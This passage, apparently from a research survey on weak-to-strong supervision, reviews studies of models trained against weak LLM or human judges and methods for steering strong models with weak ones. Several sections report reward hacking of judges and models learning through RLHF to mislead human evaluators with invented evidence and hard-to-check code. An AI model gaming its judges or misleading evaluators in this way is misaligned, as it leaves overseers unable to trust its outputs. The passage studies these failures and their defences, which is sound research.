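In newer experiments, the initial improvement is sometimes missing. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with GRPO. Fixed language-model judges supplied the rewards by answering "yes" or "no" without working through the problem or seeing the true answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start, which makes some of the pairings very similar to the running example:

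| Judge | Trained model | Problems solved, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 61% → 47% | 55% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |

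In the fifth row, the judge starts with a t/f of 2.2, slightly better than the judge in the running example. By the end, t/f was at most 1.3, even assuming the judge then accepted every right answer. Accuracy didn't rise at all, although the filtering rule predicted a large improvement. Many of the mistakes were ordinary. One accepted solution was right until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

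As a control, Wang rewarded the 1.5B model for truly correct answers, and its accuracy rose by 5 points. The same control didn't measurably help the 0.5B model, so the judge may not be why that model didn't improve.

Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the model it trained, and the two were about equally good at the problems. The study had only two to four runs per pairing, and an AI model carried out the computations under Wang's direction. Its clearest pattern is that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less badly by the end. According to Wang, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a judge weaker than the trained model, and weakening that judge further led the model to exploit it sooner.

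In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested smaller judges on open-ended instructions. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b gave to answers. They then used these judges to supply the rewards for training models with four to eight billion parameters, so some judges were much smaller than the models they trained.

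Most of the trained models reached the judge's maximum score of 9. The large model's ratings of the answers eventually fell under every judge that gave its score without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as in 2022, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it.

Models trained against judges that had learned to imitate the large model's reasoning learned to deceive the large model as well. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because the scores the large model gave kept rising, but the researchers found the deception when they read the answers. One of the trained models also beat a much stronger competitor in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. An independent evaluator is therefore not a safe check if it shares the weak judge's blind spots.

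### People who approve more wrong answers

Human evaluators can have the same problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check answers from seven-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 people had three minutes to check each argument and could consult the passage. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to read and test each one.

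Automated systems, not these people, supplied the rewards. For the reading task, the rewards came from a network trained either on human verdicts about similar arguments or on general chat preferences. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
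|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised the overall approval rate by 6 to 14 points but hardly changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the effect isn't due to a change in which questions it missed.

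Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes either, since they spent as much time on the trained models' answers, or slightly more, and wrote slightly more tests for their programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

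The study measured false approvals and didn't test whether the models were trying to deceive anyone. It covered two tasks, one level of evaluator skill, and right-or-wrong verdicts under time limits. People with more time or better tools might have done better. Still, after the models were trained against a stand-in for human judgment, people who weren't involved in the training approved their wrong answers more often.

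### Judges and writers with the same blind spots

A developer might hope that a judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the writer's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how similar two models are:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

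Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Good models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

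Errors also become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared those of similar ability from different developers. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it is weaker evidence about long answers. But shared errors are a problem for a developer who uses a small model to judge a larger one from the same family, because the small model may accept the same mistakes the larger one makes.

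Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can do. Suppose a large panel of judges like the one in the running example decides by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts nearly all right answers and almost no wrong ones. If instead a fifth of the wrong answers fool every judge, the panel accepts those too, and only 88% of the answers it accepts are right. Each judge accepts 40% of wrong answers in both cases.

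The panel's 88% is still much better than a single judge's 75%, so the panel is useful for light selection. It works less well for training, because the only wrong answers that now reliably earn a reward are those the judges misjudge in the same way. Yue and Vance saw little benefit from a panel. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states, and the trained models refused to answer about 85% and 95% of the other capitals they had known.

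### Limiting the damage

The simplest defence is to optimise less. In the example with the overrated answers, the developer could stop at four samples, or train with a strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the judge scores rejected answers 0, accepted answers 1 and overrated answers 2. Under the objective that DPO maximises, with β = 1, overrated answers grow from 1% to only 3% of the total, and 66% of answers are right. With β = 0.2, overrated answers make up 70% of the total, and only 23% of answers are right.

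Experiments only partly support this. In Yue and Vance's runs without a KL penalty, models changed many more of their answers than in runs with one, and accuracy fell by half in two cases. But Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve quality at a given distance from the original model. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent the eventual fall in quality. Limiting optimisation also limits the benefit of a good judge, and the judge's own scores can't be used to decide when to stop, because they keep rising.

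Another option is to retrain the judge on the model's latest answers. *EvoRS* (2026) explains the need for this by noting that a judge can be accurate on a fixed test set and still fail to separate the answers that the changing model now writes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, and proposes updating it along with the model it trains. From their curve for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new judge for each, would add

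βd log k

to the final quality. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. They derived this by assuming that every new judge is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up, and they didn't test it.

Retraining the judge has a more basic limit when the supervisor is weak, because it only brings the judge closer to whoever labels the new answers. If people label a fluent but false argument as correct, the new judge learns to approve it. Gao and colleagues excluded this problem by treating their large reward model as the truth, while Wen and colleagues measured it directly. New labels help most when the labeller can recognise the mistake once it becomes common, as with the excessive apologies.

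Some evidence also supports using judges from different families. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges and showed them to a Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but some that had fooled the larger Qwen judges did. According to Yue and Vance's summary of earlier research, groups of reward models reduce the problem without removing it, partly because the models share errors. Variety is worth having, but the developer should check it by comparing the judges' mistakes rather than by counting how many companies the judges come from.

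The developer can also restart from the pretrained model in each round, as Ye and colleagues did in ILR. Restarting may explain part of ILR's advantage over DPO, but it doesn't remove any bad answers the judge has put into the training set.

For some purposes, using no judge may work better than using a weak one. Yue and Vance also rewarded models for giving the answer that at least 20 of their own 32 original samples agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when there was none. This worked about as well as rewarding true answers, and the models declined to answer for only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they had known. However, it mainly taught them when to abstain, and one overconfident model needed a much higher agreement threshold. Choosing the threshold requires some questions with known answers.

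### The worst case under imitation

Imitation has a more predictable worst case. In the running example, a perfect copy of the weak model is right 40% of the time, and the developer can see what its answers would be like by reading the weak model's answers before training. Forgetting can make the model worse on other tasks, but a mistake the weak model makes 1% of the time stays at about 1% in a perfect copy.

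Selection has a similar guarantee only when it is light. With best-of-4, the kind of answer the judge overrates can't exceed 4% of the total. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty has no useful limit, and a mistake that neither model often made before can become common.

In the example with the overrated answers, best-of-4 is right 72% of the time, while a perfect copy of the weak model is right 40% of the time. Best-of-64 is also right only 40% of the time, and with more samples than that, imitation is better. Goel and colleagues found that shared mistakes hurt imitation too, since strong models gained less from weak labels when the two models made similar mistakes. Hard training against a judge can do more harm, because those shared mistakes can become most of what the strong model writes.

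## Can a weak model steer a strong one without writing its answers or passing final verdicts?

A weak model can comment on a strong model's answer, provide a rough draft for the strong model to rewrite, or show which choices its own training made more likely. The strong model still writes the final text, and the weak model doesn't decide whether an answer is right. All three approaches have improved strong models in experiments, but most of the successes depended on known correct answers at some stage.

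### Comments instead of verdicts

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, first tested critiques on strong models whose parameters stayed fixed:

1. The strong model answers a question.
2. The weak model reads the question and the answer and writes a critique.
3. The strong model reads all of this and writes a revised answer.

The critique doesn't have to identify the mistake. If the strong model already has the knowledge it needs, a hint that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking may be enough.

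The tests were IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit; GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions; and 60 competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. On IFEval and GPQA Diamond, the critic was a Phi-4 model with 3.8 billion parameters, and the strong model had 14 billion. On AIME, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters criticised one with eight billion.

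| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critique | At least one of 16 right, alone | At least one of 16 right, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

With one attempt, only the IFEval gain is large. The AIME gain is two problems. The last two columns measure coverage, so a developer would still need a judge to find the right answer among the 16 attempts.

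Each revised answer also requires the strong model to write twice, so it is fairer to compare eight revised answers with 16 ordinary ones. With critiques, coverage is then higher on IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%) and GPQA Diamond (86.4% against 83.8%), but slightly lower on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

The study has no control in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique or after criticising itself. A related test suggests that this omission matters. Jin and colleagues reused one critique per question for all 16 answers. On GPQA Diamond, coverage was 92.4% when they chose critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 83.3% when they chose critiques that had done the opposite. The lower figure is about the same as with no critique.

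On IFEval, though, the strong model scored 88.0% even with the harmful critiques, about ten points more than with no critique. Much of the IFEval gain may come from giving the strong model a second pass over its instructions, regardless of what the critiques said.

### When a critique is worth more than a verdict

Suppose revision repairs a share g of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones. If the strong model starts out right a share p of the time, its accuracy after revision is

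p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g

Revision therefore helps when

g/h > p/(1 − p)

In the running example, p is 60%, so critiques raise accuracy only if they fix wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If they fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 10% of right ones, accuracy rises to 66%, compared with 75% when the weak judge selects. If the strong model were right 90% of the time, the fixing rate would have to be more than nine times the spoiling rate. A judge used for selection only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, however good the strong model is. Critiques from a weak model become riskier as the strong model improves, unless the strong model learns to ignore bad ones.

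Critiques help more than selection when right answers are rare. If 1% of samples are right, selection by the judge in the running example raises this to only 2%. A critic that repaired 5% of the wrong answers would raise it to about 6%, even if it spoiled 10% of the right ones. Revision can also produce a right answer when none of the original samples was right, which selection can't do.

### Training the benefit in

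A developer may not want to run a critic for every question. Jin and colleagues therefore train the strong model to behave as if it had already read the critique:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer.
3. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful according to a rubric.
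4. The strong model reads its original answer twice, once with the critique in its prompt and once without. At every token, training moves the probabilities it gives without the critique towards those it gives with it.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose the weak model's critique contains a warning that a solution counts one case twice. With that warning in its prompt, the strong model will probably assign a lower probability to the second count. Training then lowers that probability even when the warning is absent. The training target comes from the strong model, so the strong model is never trained to match the weak model's probabilities.

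Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on held-out GPQA questions. Both are the best results from several checkpoints, which the researchers compared on the test questions. The IFEval gain lasted until the end of training, but the GPQA score fell back to 39.3% by the last round, which is only about one more correct answer out of 121 than at the start.

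The filter also needs true answers. A program can provide them for checkable instructions, and GPQA has an answer key, but a developer with only a weak supervisor would have neither on the hardest tasks. The filter can also keep a critique that fixed nothing, because it doesn't require the original answer to be wrong.

The results include no student trained on the weak model's answers and none trained only on its own correct samples, though the same answer key would have allowed this. They show that critiques can be part of a successful training method, but not whether critiques work better than imitating the weak model or how much they add to the answer-key filter.

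### Rewriting weak demonstrations

A developer can also keep the weak model as a writer but treat its demonstrations as drafts:

1. The weak model writes demonstrations.
2. The strong model reads one or more of them and writes its own answer to each prompt.
3. The developer fine-tunes the strong model on the new answers.

This relabelling differs from iterative label refinement because no weak judge decides whether the new answer is better. The drafts only have to show the strong model which task to do. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) presented this kind of approach in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*. According to Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, such refinement methods often recover only part of the gap to strong supervision.

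A simple calculation shows one reason for this. Assume that the strong model treats the demonstrations D as independent work by one kind of writer, c, and tries to write in the same way. Its answers then follow

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(c | D) p(y | x, c)

where the sum runs over the kinds of writer it considers possible. Suppose these are an expert, who is right 90% of the time, and a novice, who is right 40% of the time. The strong model can recognise mistakes but starts with no idea which writer it should resemble.

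After one right and one wrong demonstration, the probability that the novice wrote them is 73%, and 54% of the strong model's answers will be right. After ten demonstrations, four of them right, the odds in favour of the novice are about 1,800 to 1, and the rewritten answers are hardly better than the originals. More demonstrations therefore only make the strong model more likely to write badly.

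An instruction to correct mistakes should weaken this effect in a real model, but it can't supply information that the demonstrations consistently leave out. If every weak summary of a company report omits the profit figures, the summaries don't show whether the user dislikes figures or the writer forgot them. A strong model that ignores the drafts avoids their mistakes, but then the developer is training it on its own unselected answers, with no information about which are right.

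Park and colleagues tested a close relative of relabelling. They put a correct solution by a smaller model into the strong model's prompt, and trained the strong model to match the token probabilities it produced with that solution in view. These are the results for Qwen3 models, with a teacher of four billion parameters and a student of eight billion. Scores after training are averages over five checkpoints:

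| Training | AIME 2024 | Knights & Knaves | String manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Matching itself with a correct draft in view | 15.9% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| SFT on the teacher's correct solutions | 45.4% | 62.5% | 38.0% |

Knights & Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. On all three tests, the student learned much more by copying the correct solutions than by using them as background reading, which on AIME left it worse than before training. The teachers had already learned these tasks through reinforcement learning and were well ahead of the student, which favours copying. Still, training with a correct solution from a smaller model doesn't always help.

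### Weak text in a strong model's reasoning

*Allspark* gives more direct evidence of how a weak model's text affects a strong model. In its experiments, two models take turns extending the same chain of reasoning, and the strong one writes the final answer. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model working alone solved 96.9% of 128 mathematics problems. The score fell to 93.0% when an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote alternate stretches of the reasoning, and to 89.8% when the small model had been trained to solve problems alone with ordinary reinforcement learning.

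The small model did better after it was trained to steer another model. In the *Allspark* method, it trains alongside a frozen copy of itself and earns a reward when the copy's final answer is correct. A stronger model then replaces the copy. Paired with the stronger model, the four-billion-parameter model scored 96.1% in mathematics, slightly below its score alone, and 82.8% on logic questions, up from 81.2%. The researchers used the same questions to choose the training checkpoint, so these scores may be slightly inflated.

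Larger models gained more on 96 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, improved from 78.1% to at most 81.6% when it alternated with a trained partner of 276 billion parameters. The same partner raised the score of Kimi K2.6, a model from a different developer, by 11.5 points. Some of that gain may come from a difference in the test conditions, because the alternating procedure forced a final answer when the reasoning reached its length limit, while Kimi alone had to finish without that help.

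This method doesn't change the strong model's parameters, so bad reasoning from the weak model can't do lasting damage. But the weak model writes part of the solution, and its reward during training depends on the true answers.

### Transferring what the weak model learned

Some recent methods use neither the weak model's text nor its verdicts. They start from on-policy distillation (OPD), which minimises the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. The student writes all of the text but still learns to imitate the teacher.

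A weak model that has been through reinforcement learning also has an earlier version, and the difference between the two records what it learned. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, measure the difference by

Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

where the two terms come from the weak model after and before its training. Δ is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely.

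The example of 7 × 8 shows why this could work better than copying. Suppose a weak model answers "56" 20% of the time and "54" 80% of the time before training, and 40% and 60% of the time afterward. Training has multiplied the probability of "56" by 2 and that of "54" by 0.75. If the strong model starts at 60% and 40%, applying the same factors and rescaling makes it answer "56" 80% of the time. If it instead learned to imitate the trained weak model perfectly, it would answer "56" only 40% of the time.

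The result depends on where the weak model started before training. If it had started at 50% for each answer and ended at the same 40% for the right answer and 60% for the wrong one, transferring that change would lower the strong model's accuracy from 60% to 50%. So a weak model that is wrong most of the time can still improve the strong one, as long as its training moved it towards better answers.

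The log-ratio also has a theoretical interpretation. As with DPO, the best solution under a KL penalty β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward. Taking logarithms gives

Δ(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so Δ ranks those answers exactly as the reward did. A strong model trained to raise Δ therefore learns from the weak model's old reward without calculating it. This assumes that the weak model's training reached the best solution. A small model may have found only the improvements within its ability, or picked up side effects.

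### Two methods that need no checker during transfer

Direct-OPD, the method of Feng and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The strong model writes an answer.
2. At each token, both versions of the weak model calculate probabilities for the strong model's likeliest choices.
3. Training raises the probability of choices with a positive log-ratio and lowers that of choices with a negative one.
4. A KL penalty keeps the strong model near its starting point.

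The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. The 7-billion-parameter student already scored 56.7%. On-policy distillation (OPD) from the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. Direct-OPD also raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter student, which started even further ahead of the teacher, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

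The transfer took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. In a separate comparison on 32 A100s, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours with the small model and about 320 with the seven-billion-parameter model. Training the small model and transferring the change gave better results than training the large model directly for the same number of steps.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* proposes a related method, W2S-OPD, which builds an artificial teacher out of three models. It adds the weak models' difference to the strong model's logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into token probabilities:

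softmax(z_strong + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z⁺ comes from the better weak model, z⁻ from the worse one, and α sets the size of the change. With α = 1, this is the same multiplication and rescaling as in the example above. The strong model then learns from the artificial teacher by OPD on its own answers.

The two weak models can be separate off-the-shelf models rather than versions of one model before and after reinforcement learning. One experiment used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which averaged 1.7% and 14.9% on four mathematics tests. The eight-billion-parameter student improved from 17.0% to 23.0% on the same tests, and from 57.6% to 58.8% on three coding tests. Both weak models were less accurate than the student, and the method produced the training signal without using the correct answers.

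This is unusually close to the situation of a developer who has only weak supervision. But almost half of the mathematics gain came from a single test, and the comparison doesn't include a student trained by imitation or one trained without any weak model.

A third version gives one weak model a correct hint and then a wrong one, and uses the difference between the resulting probabilities. It raised the mathematics score by 1.4 points and the coding score by 1.1, but it requires reference solutions.

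### Scaling the strong model's own updates

On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), from Park and colleagues, uses the weak model's change to speed up the strong model's own reinforcement learning. As in GRPO, a checker marks a group of the strong model's answers. For each token, the marks produce an update g, a list of numbers that says how much to raise or lower each possible token's score. If d is the direction in which the weak model's scores moved during its own training, scaled to length 1, OPRD replaces g with

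g + λ(d · g)d

The term d · g measures how far the update points along the weak model's direction. If λ = 0.5 and d = (1, 0), an update of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), and (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1). The weak model determines which part of the update to enlarge, but the checker determines that part's sign, so the strong model can move against the weak model's change when the rewards favour doing so. Park and colleagues phase in the enlargement of these opposing updates because they are less reliable early in training.

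OPRD had a clear advantage in their tests, but it requires much more than the other transfer methods because the checker has to mark the strong model's own answers throughout training. A developer with such a checker could already train the strong model by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the weak model mainly speeds up training. OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than GRPO.

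### How transfer compares with direct imitation

In every row of this table, the weak teacher had already been through reinforcement learning, and OPD imitates that teacher directly:

| Test and method | Teacher | Student before training | After OPD | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1.5B to 7B, Direct-OPD | 51.3% | 56.7% | About 50% | 63.1% |
| Four mathematics tests, 4B to 8B, W2S-OPD | 48.8% | 17.0% | 46.5% | 51.8% |
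| Three coding tests, 4B to 8B, W2S-OPD | 61.5% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 60.9% |
| Four mathematics tests, 4B to 8B, OPRD | 38.7% | 26.0% | 39.4% | 51.9% |
| Four sets of puzzles, 4B to 8B, OPRD | 44.7% | 5.0% | 42.8% | 55.2% |

(The trained students' scores in the OPRD rows are averages over five checkpoints, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final result.)

Transfer beat imitation in every row, but the teacher was initially less accurate than the student only in the first. In the others, a smaller model that had trained on the task taught a larger one that hadn't, and imitation alone often improved the larger model substantially. These rows support transfer as a way to save computing time, but they are weaker evidence about a supervisor that is worse at the task than the model it supervises.

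Park and colleagues also reran several methods on AIME 2024, Knights & Knaves and string manipulation. These are the averages, with a teacher at 44.0% and a student that started at 13.2%:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | 37.8% |
| GRPO, no weak teacher | 45.4% |
| OPD | 45.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's correct solutions | 48.6% |
| W2S-OPD | 49.2% |
| OPRD | 60.8% |

Direct-OPD did worse than plain imitation here, and W2S-OPD was almost level with SFT on filtered demonstrations. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers but note that both methods are sensitive to the strength of the transferred change. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Direct-OPD may also suit students that are already good at the task, since it adjusts their starting behaviour and penalises them for moving away from it. A student that starts far behind its teacher has more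 to gain from imitating it.

### When the change misleads

The weak model's log-ratio can become unreliable on text that neither of its versions would have written. Both probabilities may be tiny, and their ratio can be large without meaning much. Feng and colleagues found that a higher average log-ratio didn't always come with higher accuracy, so a strong model can overoptimise this signal as it can a judge's score. In one test, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer gave an average AIME score of 48.8%, compared with 45.6% for the first 6,000. They suggest that the later tokens were too unlike the text familiar to the small models.

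The teacher's change during training can also include habits unrelated to correctness. On the Color Cube puzzle, one of Park and colleagues' teachers had learned early in its training to give much shorter answers. OPRD transferred this habit, and the student's accuracy stalled at 52.5%. When the researchers measured the teacher's change from a later checkpoint, after its answers had shortened, the student reached 89.5%. They could see the problem because they had true scores, and a developer without such scores might have accepted the stalled model.

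Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, tested W2S-OPD independently, though their better model was stronger than the student. For a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters, W2S-OPD raised coverage over 16 attempts at competition mathematics from 53.2% to 57.8%, while OPD with reverse KL left it at 53.2%. With Llama models, however, the student's exact-match score on question answering fell from 54.2% to 3.4% after W2S-OPD, mostly because its answers no longer had the required format. When the formatting error was ignored, the score was 34.7%, compared with 66.4% after OPD.

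OPRD can do little when the strong model's answers all get the same mark, because there is no update to enlarge. For example, a 1.7-billion-parameter student that gave mostly invalid answers to Knights & Knaves puzzles stayed below 20% with OPRD. It reached 40.5% with OPD, which gives a signal for every token whether or not the answer is correct. The teacher was the larger model in that test, but a strong student could face the same problem on tasks where it almost never succeeds.

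### What each approach requires

| | Who writes the text | What the weak model must get right | Where true answers enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques | The strong model writes and revises the answer | Its comments must repair enough wrong answers to outweigh the right ones they spoil | In the training filter; not needed when revising at answer time |
| Relabelling | The weak model writes drafts, and the strong model writes the answers used for training | Its drafts must make clear what the user wants | Not needed in the basic method; Park and colleagues used only correct drafts |
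| Transfer of a change | The strong model | Its change, or its lead over a worse model, must favour better choices in the strong model's text | In the weak model's own reinforcement learning, and also on the strong model's answers in OPRD; not needed when comparing two sizes of model |

Without true answers, a developer could still use critiques at answer time, basic relabelling, or the difference between two sizes of model. Critiques produced large measured gains only on IFEval, where much of the improvement may come from having a second attempt, and only one set of results supports the size comparison. The developer would also have trouble noticing if any of these methods made the strong model worse.

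A person could take the weak model's place in some of these approaches but not all. People can write comments and rough drafts, and may find either easier than writing a finished answer. Transfer, however, requires token probabilities from before and after training, which a person can't supply. To supervise a strong model this way, people first have to train a small model well enough to shift its probabilities in the right direction. The quality of their demonstrations or judgments matters at that stage instead.
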